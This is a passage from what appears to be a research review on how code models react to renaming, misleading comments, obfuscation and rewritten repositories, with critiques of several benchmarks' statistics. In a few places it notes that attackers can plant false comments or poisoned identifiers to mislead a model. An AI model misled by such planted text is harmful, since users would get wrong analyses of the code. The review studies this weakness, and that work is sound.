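The two studies' scores for the two models differ by 13 and 22 points on the unmutated programs. These differences are as large as most of the effects the studies attribute to mutation. Something in the prompts, settings or scoring must strongly affect the scores, so neither model's result can be treated as a fixed property of the model.

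Reliance on names alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy in the second study. Structural edits lowered its accuracy to about the same level as renaming did, and when Spiess and colleagues left the code unchanged and altered only the inputs, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. New inputs would not have affected a model that relied on names, but a model that had memorised the published answers would do worse after any change, as GPT-5.2 did. Contamination is therefore a plausible explanation, but an inconsistent amount of reasoning could also be responsible, because Spiess and colleagues used the commercial services' default settings and did not control how long the models reasoned.

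Gemini 3 Pro remained accurate, scoring 95.8% after structural edits and 99.4% on new inputs. It also predicted all ten new outputs correctly for 97% of programs, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2. Most other models' accuracy changed little when the code was mutated, and Spiess and colleagues conclude that models are mostly robust to these transformations. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had moderate losses, falling from 67.8% to about 61% after either kind of mutation.

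### Meaningless names and misleading names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues tested their idea that code has two channels, structure and names, by changing only the names. They used four kinds of replacement: numbered placeholders such as `var1`, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour. For example, a function that adds numbers might be renamed `compute_max`.

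For output prediction, they chose programs with many branches: 37 from ClassEval (a collection of Python classes) and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They ran every program five times. The table averages their results over four models: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
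| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Le and colleagues conclude that accuracy is tightly linked to naming cues. But if the models were using names to guess what the code does, misleading names should lower accuracy the most, and on LiveCodeBench they lowered it the least. Look-alike strings lowered it the most in both collections, but much of that loss probably comes from the difficulty of keeping track of variables whose names are hard to tell apart. Placeholders are easy to tell apart and still lowered accuracy by 4 and 7 points, which is better evidence that names matter. The ClassEval figures are imprecise because each program accounts for 2.7 points.

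Part of the effect is memorisation, which Le and colleagues tested directly. They gave each program a new input with a different correct output, then counted how often a model answered with the old output from the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this for 13 programs with the original names, five with look-alike strings as names and two with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were nine, five and three, while DeepSeek V3 never did it. Familiar names seem to help the first two models retrieve a stored answer.

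Misleading names did more harm in an experiment with smaller models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave seven models 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had already worked through. They changed names and also flattened the control flow by cutting the code into pieces and adding a dispatcher that decides which piece runs next.

| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened control flow |
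|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% |

The first two models, both trained to reason step by step, did just as well without meaningful names, so they could evidently work out these programs from the code. They still lost about 11 or 12 points when the names were misleading. Misleading names hardly affected the students on average. The experiment used only 20 functions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

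### Describing what a program is for

Names matter much more when the task is to describe a program's purpose. Le and colleagues asked the same four large models for summaries, which GPT-4o scored against a reference. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a class as the game Minesweeper, but without the original names it described line by line how a grid was updated and never mentioned the game.

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
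|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The ClassEval scores are for summaries of whole classes. The smaller effect on LiveCodeBench makes sense because variable names in contest programs are already short, with a median length of about two characters compared with eight in ClassEval, and the algorithms are often recognisable from structure alone.

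A lower summary score is weak evidence of a shortcut, because renaming removes information about the program's purpose. A summary that accurately describes the grid updates may score low because the reference summary mentions Minesweeper. But the rules remain in the code, so an expert reader might have recognised the game. Asking programmers to summarise the same renamed classes would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

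### Finding the same bug twice

The largest experiment concerns fault localisation, which means finding the line that contains a bug. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models*, started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a description of what it should do. The 2026 version tests ten models on 750,013 tasks, in four steps:

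1. Plant one of four kinds of bug, such as a loop that stops one round early or a `+` changed to `-`.
2. Ask each model for the line number of the bug, and discard the task if no model finds it.
3. For each model, take the bugs it found and apply meaning-preserving mutations to those programs.
4. Ask the model for the line number again.

The models failed to find the same bug in 78% of cases. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning depends on features that don't affect what the code does.

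However, they report no second run on the unmutated programs and no temperature setting. They mutated only programs on which a model had already succeeded, so some of the 78% is the selection effect described earlier. That share could be large, because the models often missed the bugs even in the unmutated programs. In the 2025 version of the study, nine models found between 8% and 17% of the off-by-one errors in Python. If a model had a 22% chance of finding any bug, independently on each attempt, it would fail to repeat 78% of its successes even without mutation.

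The results for repeated mutation support the same conclusion. The models found 42.9% of the Python bugs again after one mutation and 29.3% after eight, a drop of about 1.9 percentage points per extra mutation. Extending that trend back to zero mutations gives about 45%, far below the study's baseline of 100%. The same calculation for Java gives 17%. Either the first mutation is much more harmful than any later one, or the models would have missed many of these bugs on a second attempt even without mutation.

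The type of mutation made some difference:

| Mutation | Bugs found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Dead code | 20.4% |

The same selection effect applies to all three rows, so the differences between them are more informative than their levels. Dead code can distract models. In a program that simulates a car, one model blamed a logging call inside a block that never runs and missed the bug in the car's movement. But inserted lines also change the correct line number by moving the bug further down the file. A model that identifies the right statement but miscounts the lines gets no credit, and the programs average over 300 lines. Miscounting might also help explain why 56% of the bugs that models found were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Asking models to quote the faulty line would avoid this problem.

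Shuffling the order of functions in Java lowered accuracy by 83%, and Haroon and colleagues treat this as a sign that position matters. But the average loss after a single mutation in Java was 84%, so shuffling was not unusually harmful.

### Is a misleading comment only surface form?

Adding the comment `# Adds up the odd numbers` to `sum_even` doesn't change what the program does, so the comment is by definition part of the program's surface form. But a comment also describes the code, and readers normally have good reason to believe the description. A false comment can therefore mislead them about what the code does, unlike an extra blank line.

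How a model should respond depends on the question. If it has to predict the output for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the code determines the answer, and a model that answers 4 has relied on the comment instead of the code. If it has to find a bug and has no other description of what the function should do, the comment is relevant evidence, because either the comment or the comparison is wrong, and the code alone can't show which.

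Haroon and colleagues gave the models a separate description of the intended behaviour, so a careful reader could dismiss a comment that contradicted it. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a bug in a program that places queens on a chessboard, but chose a different line after they renamed a function and a variable and added a comment that misdescribed a function. Another of their sample comments, "Summon ancient dragons", is merely irrelevant. Results averaged over both kinds of comment don't show whether false claims misled the models or extra text distracted them. In the 2025 version, the model under test wrote its own misleading comments, names and dead code, so different models were tested on different mutants.

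Comparing true, false, irrelevant and missing comments on the same programs would separate these effects. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen made part of this comparison for names. After renaming, the two most accurate models had trouble only when the new names were misleading. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, also kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code. Such failures matter in practice because an attacker can write false comments. They show that a model relies too heavily on names or comments, but it may still be able to work out what the code does.

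### Longer reasoning and running the code

Models that write out intermediate steps are much better at predicting outputs. Spiess and colleagues found that extra training on reasoning raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.5% to 38.5%. But the model, like others, was generally less accurate when a program made more decisions before producing its output.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) found that models did much better with reasoning switched on than off. But even the best setting's accuracy fell from 93.0% on shorter inputs to 77.0% on longer ones, and it stayed below 66% when the task was to give the program's state partway through. Since no one had disguised the code, the 16-point fall shows how much a longer calculation alone can lower accuracy. A mutation that lengthens the calculation may therefore lower accuracy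 without showing that the model relies on surface form.

It is less clear whether reasoning makes a model more robust, as opposed to more accurate. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested seven models, including four reasoning models. Two of the reasoning models had the highest scores of all seven but still lost more than 10 points to misleading names. The other two got only 5 to 6% of the original programs right, so they had little accuracy to lose. The 2025 version of Haroon and colleagues' study ranked reasoning models among the worst at finding bugs, but the 2026 version, which counts Claude and Gemini as reasoning models, ranks the category among the best. A controlled test would vary only the amount of reasoning and compare how much accuracy is lost to mutation at each level.

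Letting a model run the code changes what the test measures. A model that can execute `sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4])` gets 6 from the original and from every meaning-preserving mutant. The Python interpreter computes that answer, so it stays the same whether or not the model understands the code. The studies by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, Le and colleagues, and Haroon and colleagues tested models that could only read the code, so their results don't show how the same models would do with an interpreter.

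Running code is less helpful for other tasks. It can show that an output is wrong without showing which line is at fault. Older fault-localisation methods look for that line by comparing many test runs, and comments and names do not affect them. To find a security flaw by running a program, a model must first find an input that triggers it. Test runs also cannot recover the word "Minesweeper" after a class has been renamed `class1`.

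### Do stronger models still lose accuracy?

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska claim that larger models and more training code will not fix the weakness, because it comes from a lack of formal semantic constraints. Haroon and colleagues are also pessimistic, because they found gains of only 1 to 2% between successive versions of Claude and Gemini.

Neither study establishes that scaling can't help. The nine models in the first study differ in training data, age and purpose as well as size, and the largest drops it reports probably come from programs that could not be mutated. The second study measured its gains on a test with no rerun baseline. The theoretical argument doesn't establish it either, because a model without formal constraints can't guarantee a correct answer but may still be right almost every time, as Gemini 3 Pro was on the mutated CRUXEval programs.

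Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, provide more evidence that strong models can cope with mutated code. They tested seven models on obfuscation, which companies use to make their code hard to copy or analyse. The models translated programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, before and after five kinds of obfuscation, including renaming, adding dead code, and removing comments and spacing. A translation counted as correct if it passed the tests.

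| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% |

The two best models' scores barely changed. The weaker models' results ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 13. The test was easy, however, because the programs solve 164 well-known HumanEval problems and the input could include the original English task description. A model might therefore have written the Python solution without understanding the obfuscated code.

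Wen and colleagues also had each model clean up the obfuscated code before translating it. This lowered the accuracy of six of the seven models. With this step, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 70% of the programs that obfuscation had caused it to get wrong, but it failed on 8% of those it could already translate. The second group was so much larger that the model's overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%.

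On harder tasks, newer models still lose accuracy. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested six model-scaffold combinations on code rewritten in ways programmers might choose themselves. Relative to the original code, the success rate fell by an average of 38.0% after rewrites that changed the code's structure, 36.0% after rewrites aimed at robustness, and 31.8% after rewrites aimed at performance. Claude Opus 5, in the Claude Code scaffold, succeeded on 26% of the original tasks and on between 7% and 30% after rewriting, depending on the rewrite. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 16% to between 0% and 26%.

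These success rates mostly move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests around 30 tasks. Opus 5's fall from 26% to 16% under several of the rewrites would then mean three fewer successes. Every rewrite is also compared with the same result on the original code, so a lucky run there would make all the rewrites look harmful. Luck is less likely to explain an average over six combinations. The low starting scores fit Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' finding that models answer less consistently on tasks they do badly. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 solved nearly all the tasks on which they were robust, whereas Opus 5 failed about three-quarters of its tasks on the original code.

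## Tests that mix meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits

Most of the experiments described so far used only edits meant to preserve behaviour, but other studies also include edits that change it. The most direct test is to show the model two programs and ask whether they always produce the same output.

### Where the pairs come from

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) introduced SeqCoBench, an early benchmark of this kind built from short Python exercises. Four families of edits preserve a function's behaviour: renaming, adding dead code, swapping operands and exchanging loops. Five others replace an operator or a truth value with its opposite, such as `+` with `-`. The benchmark also pairs functions with unrelated ones. The test set has 1,860 equivalent and 2,555 different pairs. The exercises come with unit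 tests, but Maveli and colleagues did not check that every edited program compiles, so the labels depend heavily on the edit rules being correct.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, wanted pairs that differ by more than one small edit. Their 2,400 pairs fall into six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 different pairs:

- **C:** A compiler identifies dead code in randomly generated programs. Deleting it gives an equivalent pair, and deleting code that does run gives a different one. Here "equivalent" also requires the same internal state at matching points, which is stricter than equal output.
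- **CUDA (code for graphics processors):** A compiler writes the same calculation in two ways, for instance with its loops split up differently. The different pairs come from different calculations.
- **Assembly (low-level processor instructions):** A tool searches for faster versions of short programs. A formal proof confirms the equivalent pairs, and a failed test the different ones.
- **Python (three categories):** The programs are contest solutions that differ in variable names, in algorithm or in both. Two accepted solutions count as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected one as different.

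CETBench, the benchmark from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, applies up to five small edits in sequence. It has seven types of edit, each with a correct and a faulty version. A program with correct edits must still pass all the tests for its contest problem, and a program with a faulty edit must fail at least one. Each pair of programs starts as two copies of one program, two correct solutions to the same problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to different problems.

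### Scores on EquiBench

Li and colleagues tested 19 models, which had to answer only "yes" or "no". Any model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| How the programs differ | Average of 19 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Python, variable names | 78.1% | 96.5% |
| Python, algorithm | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Python, both | 68.5% | 88.5% |
| Assembly, faster instructions | 66.7% | 84.5% |
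| CUDA, reorganised calculation | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| C, deleted code | 49.0% | 76.2% |
| All categories | 64.0% | 82.3% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, had the best overall score, and the top four were all reasoning models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.5% when it was asked to write out its reasoning. Current models are much stronger, so the pattern of errors is now more informative than the scores.

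Several good models did worse than chance on the C programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 38.5% right and DeepSeek V3 got 41.0%. Random guessing on 400 pairs would score between 45% and 55% about 19 times in 20, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. The models must have responded to something that differs between the two kinds of pair, but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One possibility is the amount of deleted text. If the compiler's dead code tends to be longer than the live code that Li and colleagues removed, a model that judges similar-looking programs equivalent would be wrong more often than right.

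### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Accuracy on a balanced set can hide a strong bias towards one answer. OpenAI's o1-mini and the small open model Mistral-7B both got about 74% on the assembly pairs, but made opposite mistakes:

| Assembly pairs | o1-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 100 of 200 | 174 of 200 |
| Different pairs judged correctly | 197 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
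| Accuracy on all 400 | 74% | 74% |

A test using only the equivalent pairs would have measured invariance alone. Mistral-7B would have scored 87% and looked robust, while o1-mini would have scored 50% and might have seemed to react to surface form. Using only the different pairs would have reversed the ranking, with 98.5% for o1-mini and 60.5% for Mistral-7B.

Mistral-7B's other results suggest that its high invariance on assembly does not come from understanding programs. It got 50.5% right on the Python pairs that differ in variable names, the easiest category for most models, while o1-mini got 89.8%.

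Which error is worse depends on how the model is used. A developer who asks a model to check a rewritten function loses some time if the model wrongly reports a difference, but may release a bug if the model misses a real one.

### How far textual similarity gets

A method that only compares text can also predict whether two programs are equivalent, by labeling similar ones equivalent. Maveli and colleagues included eight such measures as a baseline. They scored each method by average precision, which is high if the method ranks equivalent pairs above non-equivalent ones. A random ranking would get about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set.

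The text measures scored between 48% and 55%. The best was ChrF, which compares short runs of characters. Of the eight language models prompted, only CodeLlama-13B beat it, with 71%. The larger CodeLlama-34B scored only 47%, so the 13B model's result may owe more to how it responded to the prompt than to skill. Three models ranked the pairs worse than chance.

A measure of text similarity can beat chance here without capturing anything about behaviour, because unrelated programs are easy to recognise. If each of the 341 functions in the test set has five unrelated partners, as the design implies, unrelated pairs make up 1,705 of the 2,555 non-equivalent pairs. A measure that ranked the 850 subtly broken pairs as most alike, the equivalent pairs next and the unrelated pairs last would be wrong about every subtle break, yet its average precision would be about 47%.

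EquiBench has no comparable text-only score, but Li and colleagues used the plagiarism detector Moss to measure how similar the programs in each pair look. Models judged equivalent pairs more accurately when the two programs looked alike, and nonequivalent pairs more accurately when they did not. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) conclude in the conference version of the study, *EquiBench*, that models often rely on syntactic similarity. The pattern fits that conclusion, but similar programs are also easier to compare line by line, which could explain why models did worse on equivalent pairs that look different. Difficulty less easily explains why they also did worse on nonequivalent pairs that look alike, since a careful reader would have less text to search for the difference.

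The CUDA results show the bias most clearly:

| CUDA pairs | Equivalent, judged correctly | Different, judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% |
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 62.0% |

GPT-4o called almost every pair different, so it would get the different pairs right whether or not it understood the code. Those pairs also contain different calculations, which makes them a poor test of whether a model would notice a small bug. Li and colleagues tested that separately on one example. O3-mini correctly recognised two versions of a matrix calculation as equivalent. They then deleted each of the two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other, one per test. Either deletion can corrupt the result, but o3-mini answered "equivalent" both times. It gave the right answers, with accurate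 explanations, only after they hinted that a synchronisation command was missing. One example can't establish how common such misses are.

### Small breaks in similar programs

CETBench tests small bugs on a larger scale. The table covers pairs of programs that were equivalent before editing, either two copies of one program or two correct solutions to the same problem. Each figure is the share of pairs that a model judged correctly.

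| Pair and edit | Right answer | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same program, correct edits | Equivalent | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Same program, faulty edit | Different | 0.0% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Two solutions, correct edits | Equivalent | 99.9% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 54.8% |
| Two solutions, faulty edit | Different | 0.0% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 92.6% |

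DeepSeek-Coder would have ranked first in any test of invariance, but it detected none of the meaning-changing edits in these pairs. It even classified nearly all pairs of solutions to different problems as equivalent.

GPT-5.1 makes the opposite error. It detected over 90% of the faulty edits, but it also judged 45% of the equivalent solution pairs to be different. The edits didn't cause these errors, because it did about as badly on the unedited pairs. This tendency also inflates its score in the last row, because a model that calls 45% of solution pairs different for no good reason will get about 45% of the broken pairs right without detecting the bug. When the researchers read models' written reasoning, they found many cases where the model answered "different" because of the choice of algorithm and overlooked the planted error.

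But some of the answers counted as GPT-5.1's errors may be correct. CETBench defines equivalence as the same output for any input, but its labels are based only on whether both programs solved the contest problem. If the problem specifies that `n` is at least 1, two accepted solutions may treat `n = 0` differently. The prompt leaves out the problem description, so the model has no basis for excluding that input. EquiBench avoids this by including the description and asking only about valid inputs. Asking GPT-5.1 for an input on which the outputs differ, then running both programs on it, would show how often the model was right and the label wrong.

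*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* reports a significant drop in performance after editing, but for the newer models most of the drop comes from how the scores are calculated. Editing cuts the share of equivalent pairs from half to a quarter, because the faulty edits turn half of them into different pairs. The F1 score for equivalent pairs falls as their share falls, even if a model's error rates stay the same. GPT-5-nano's F1 score fell from 81% to 73%. If equivalent and different pairs had equal weight, it would have been 81% both before and after editing.

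The type of bug also matters. Renaming a variable in some places but not others is an easy error to spot, and excluding this edit lowered the share of faulty edits that GPT-4o noticed in solution pairs from 77.4% to 65.5%. Asking GPT-4o to reason first lowered the share further, to 47.6%, while its accuracy on equivalent solution pairs rose from 71.8% to 74.6%. Reasoning therefore seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to answer "equivalent", rather than better at telling equivalent pairs from faulty ones.

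Training on such pairs made small models far better at detecting planted bugs. In pairs that started as the same program, DeepSeek-Coder detected none of the faulty edits before training and 89% after. The trained model did much worse on bugs made by people. It classified only 39% of pairs as different when one program was a rejected contest solution and the edits added no further bug. It may have learned to recognise the seven types of faulty edit more than to compare what programs do.

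### Checking code against a description

In *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, Li and Shin (2024) showed the model one program and an English description of what the program should do, so it could not look for differences between two programs' text. They used the HumanEval problems in six programming languages and introduced bugs with four classical mutation operators. From 38,018 mutants, they drew 100 for each operator and language, 2,400 in total. The model had to answer "1" if the code matched the description completely and "2" otherwise.

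The procedure counts a mutant only if the model accepted the original program. The score is the share of these mutants that the model rejected.

| Planted bug | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap an arithmetic operator | 38.7% | 90.3% |
| Change a literal value | 20.7% | 84.0% |
| Swap a comparison | 25.7% | 81.5% |
| Delete a statement | 51.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-4 missed 357 of the 2,400 mutants, or 15%. Some of these misses may be correct answers, because an equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original program. Li and Shin relied on a careful choice of operators to keep equivalent mutants rare, but such mutants often make up a similar share of what rule-based tools produce. Running HumanEval's own tests on the missed mutants would have confirmed which ones contain real bugs.

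Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score from 33% to 85%. Li and Shin take this as evidence that a little context improves the model's understanding. However, the example showed a faulty program with the answer "2", so it may just have made GPT-3.5 more likely to give that answer. Either effect would raise the score. A model that answers "2" for a random 85% of all programs, correct or not, would accept 15% of the originals and then reject 85% of their mutants, for a score of 85%. Li and Shin do not report how many correct programs GPT-3.5 rejected, which readers would need to know to detect such a bias.

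Memorisation could also raise the scores, because a model could detect that `+` has become `-` by recalling the original HumanEval solution, without working out what either version does.

### A flaw and its repair

Security gives the same problem practical importance, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version can be almost identical:

```c
void save(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[64];
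    if (n <= 65)
        memcpy(buf, src, n);
}
```

Suppose a function can copy 65 bytes into `buf`, which holds only 64, so the extra byte may overwrite other data. A vulnerability detector should change its prediction when an edit replaces `65` with `64`, which fixes the bug, but not when an edit only renames `buf`.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested this with a framework called TrapEval. They merged three collections of real vulnerabilities and made two datasets, one pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version and the other pairing it with an unrelated normal function. They then further trained (fine-tuned) five existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on this task. One version of the training used only the verdicts, and the other added step-by-step explanations written by a stronger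 model.

A vulnerability detector's score can depend heavily on which safe functions it is tested against. Suppose a detector flags every function that copies memory. If it is tested on 100 vulnerable functions that all copy memory and 100 unrelated safe functions, ten of which do, it finds every flaw and raises ten false alarms, for an F1 score of 95%. If the unrelated functions are replaced with repaired versions of the 100 vulnerable ones, which still copy memory, the detector flags all 200 functions. Its F1 score falls only to 67%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 100%, which shows the failure more clearly.

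Huang and colleagues found this pattern in the models trained only on verdicts, which scored well against unrelated functions but wrongly flagged many repaired ones. These models also became less accurate after meaning-preserving edits. Huang and colleagues call this the "Semantic Trap" and argue that the models learned to recognise code that resembles vulnerable code rather than the flaw itself. They also cite earlier benchmarks in which models without such fine-tuning failed to distinguish flawed functions from repaired ones, so fine-tuning is not the only possible cause.

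The false alarms on repaired code are the strongest part of this evidence, because we would expect them from a model that relies on a function's topic, and the unrelated functions could not have exposed that shortcut. But some of the errors may reflect missing information. Whether `save` is dangerous in practice depends on whether its callers pass an `n` of 65, which the function alone does not show.

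A third symptom is much weaker. Huang and colleagues tested whether detection depends on how much text a repair changes, as measured by CodeBLEU, a code-similarity score. The correlation was statistically significant for all five models but below 0.1 in size, where 1 is a perfect relationship. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the rankings, and with 1,000 pairs even 0.06 would be close to significant. The amount of changed text therefore has little influence on these verdicts, and their phrase "gap-dictated decisions" overstates the effect.

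Training with explanations reduced all three symptoms, but the models then missed more real flaws. A detector that flags less code overall will also wrongly flag fewer repaired functions, so part of the improvement may come from the models answering "safe" more often. Huang and colleagues are similarly cautious about the correlation, which was no longer measurable in these models. If a model finds few flaws whether the repair is large or small, the size of the repair has little variation to explain. The models' written explanations also often got the order in which code runs wrong or described behaviour that library functions don't have.

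## Trials with coding agents in rewritten repositories

A coding agent starts with a bug report and a whole repository, so it must find the faulty code before repairing it, whereas a model tested on a single function is given all the relevant code. File names, class names and folder layout guide the agent's search, and a model trained on the repository may have memorised them. Renaming can therefore lower an agent's performance either by removing useful information or by making memorised code harder to recognise.

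### Bug reports with public answers

Most trials of this kind use SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch succeeds if the hidden tests that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still do. Researchers call the developers' own fix the gold patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers.

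The issues and their gold patches are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of models reproducing them. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact change that fixed a login bug in Django, a web framework, from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the key line of a fix from only the task's identifier. These are the most striking results of a search in which another model tried many prompts, so they don't show how often models reproduce a fix in normal use.

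Remembering a fix can help even an agent that could have repaired the bug on its own. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

### Four ways to rewrite a repository

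Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether agents still succeed when a repository no longer looks familiar. Their tool, SchrodingerRepo, rewrites a task at four levels:

1. **Issue text.** One language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement is missing.
2. **Names.** A translation layer replaces the names of the project's own files, classes and functions. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` in other names too. The files on disk stay the same. The layer translates what the agent reads and converts its commands back.
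3. **Order.** The tool shuffles functions and classes within a file wherever their order doesn't matter.
4. **Local code.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form but leaves the bug in place.

The third and fourth levels affect only code related to the gold patch. Chen and colleagues kept a rewrite only if every test that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. All the agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that lets a model run commands. The table shows the share of the 500 Verified tasks that each of three models solved.

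| Rewritten | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue text | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Order within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |
| Extra actions with all four | 62% | 76% | 116% |

Renaming lowered scores the most. It alone accounts for all of DeepSeek's loss, most of GPT-5.1's and a little over half of GPT-5.4-mini's. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, so Chen and colleagues give the overall range of losses as 6.0 to 14.4 points. But they tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage into training data. On the full benchmark, losses range from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

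A larger loss on leaked tasks is consistent with memorisation, but Gemini may simply be a less robust model. Running it on the other 200 tasks would help separate the two explanations. The leakage labels are also uncertain. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the repository, and checked whether its answers contained correct details they had not yet revealed. They found such evidence for over 65% of tasks with every model, and recall of the patch or tests for over 18%. Some of these details could be guesses, since anyone who knows Django well can work out which file checks passwords. Repeating the procedure on tasks newer than the model would show how often the experts mistake a guess for recall.

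The smaller effects in the table are less certain. Reordering and local rewriting lowered pass rates by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences of that size between identical runs. Chen and colleagues state that each result averages three runs on different rewrites. Yet all 15 pass rates for rewritten tasks correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 500, and an average of three runs has only about a one-in-three chance of doing so. The figures may therefore come from single runs.

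### Where the extra effort went

Agents spent over 80% of the extra actions exploring (moving through folders, searching, reading files and running small probes) and the rest editing and testing. These shares are hard to interpret without the same breakdown for ordinary runs, because agents may spend most of their actions exploring anyway.

One Django task, an issue with a method called `get_FOO_display()`, shows the extra exploration. In the original repository, the agent searched Django's model folder for that pattern and found the faulty code at once. In the rewritten repository, it listed folders, searched source and test files, and read configuration before it confirmed the location. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

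Some of the agent's drop in performance may come from the new names being less descriptive rather than unfamiliar. In Django, a `QuerySet` is a set of results from a database query, whereas its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting.

The translation layer could also cause failures. If the hidden tests require a new function whose name a developer could guess from the project's conventions, a sensible guess in the renamed repository would follow the substitute vocabulary. The layer converts back only substitutions it has already used in that run, so the guessed name may not match the one in the tests.

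### Tasks newer than the model

To separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after all four levels of rewriting. If the rewritten code were harder or the translation layer faulty, this rate should have fallen too, so the comparison favours memorisation over a general failure to understand code.

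The pass rates alone are weak support, though. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on Verified. Losing the same proportion of 19 successes would mean four or five fewer tasks solved, or about 4 percentage points. If all 110 tasks were equally hard and each result came from one run, a real loss of that size would go unnoticed about one time in five. Differences in difficulty between tasks would make a miss less likely, but the experiment covers only one model.

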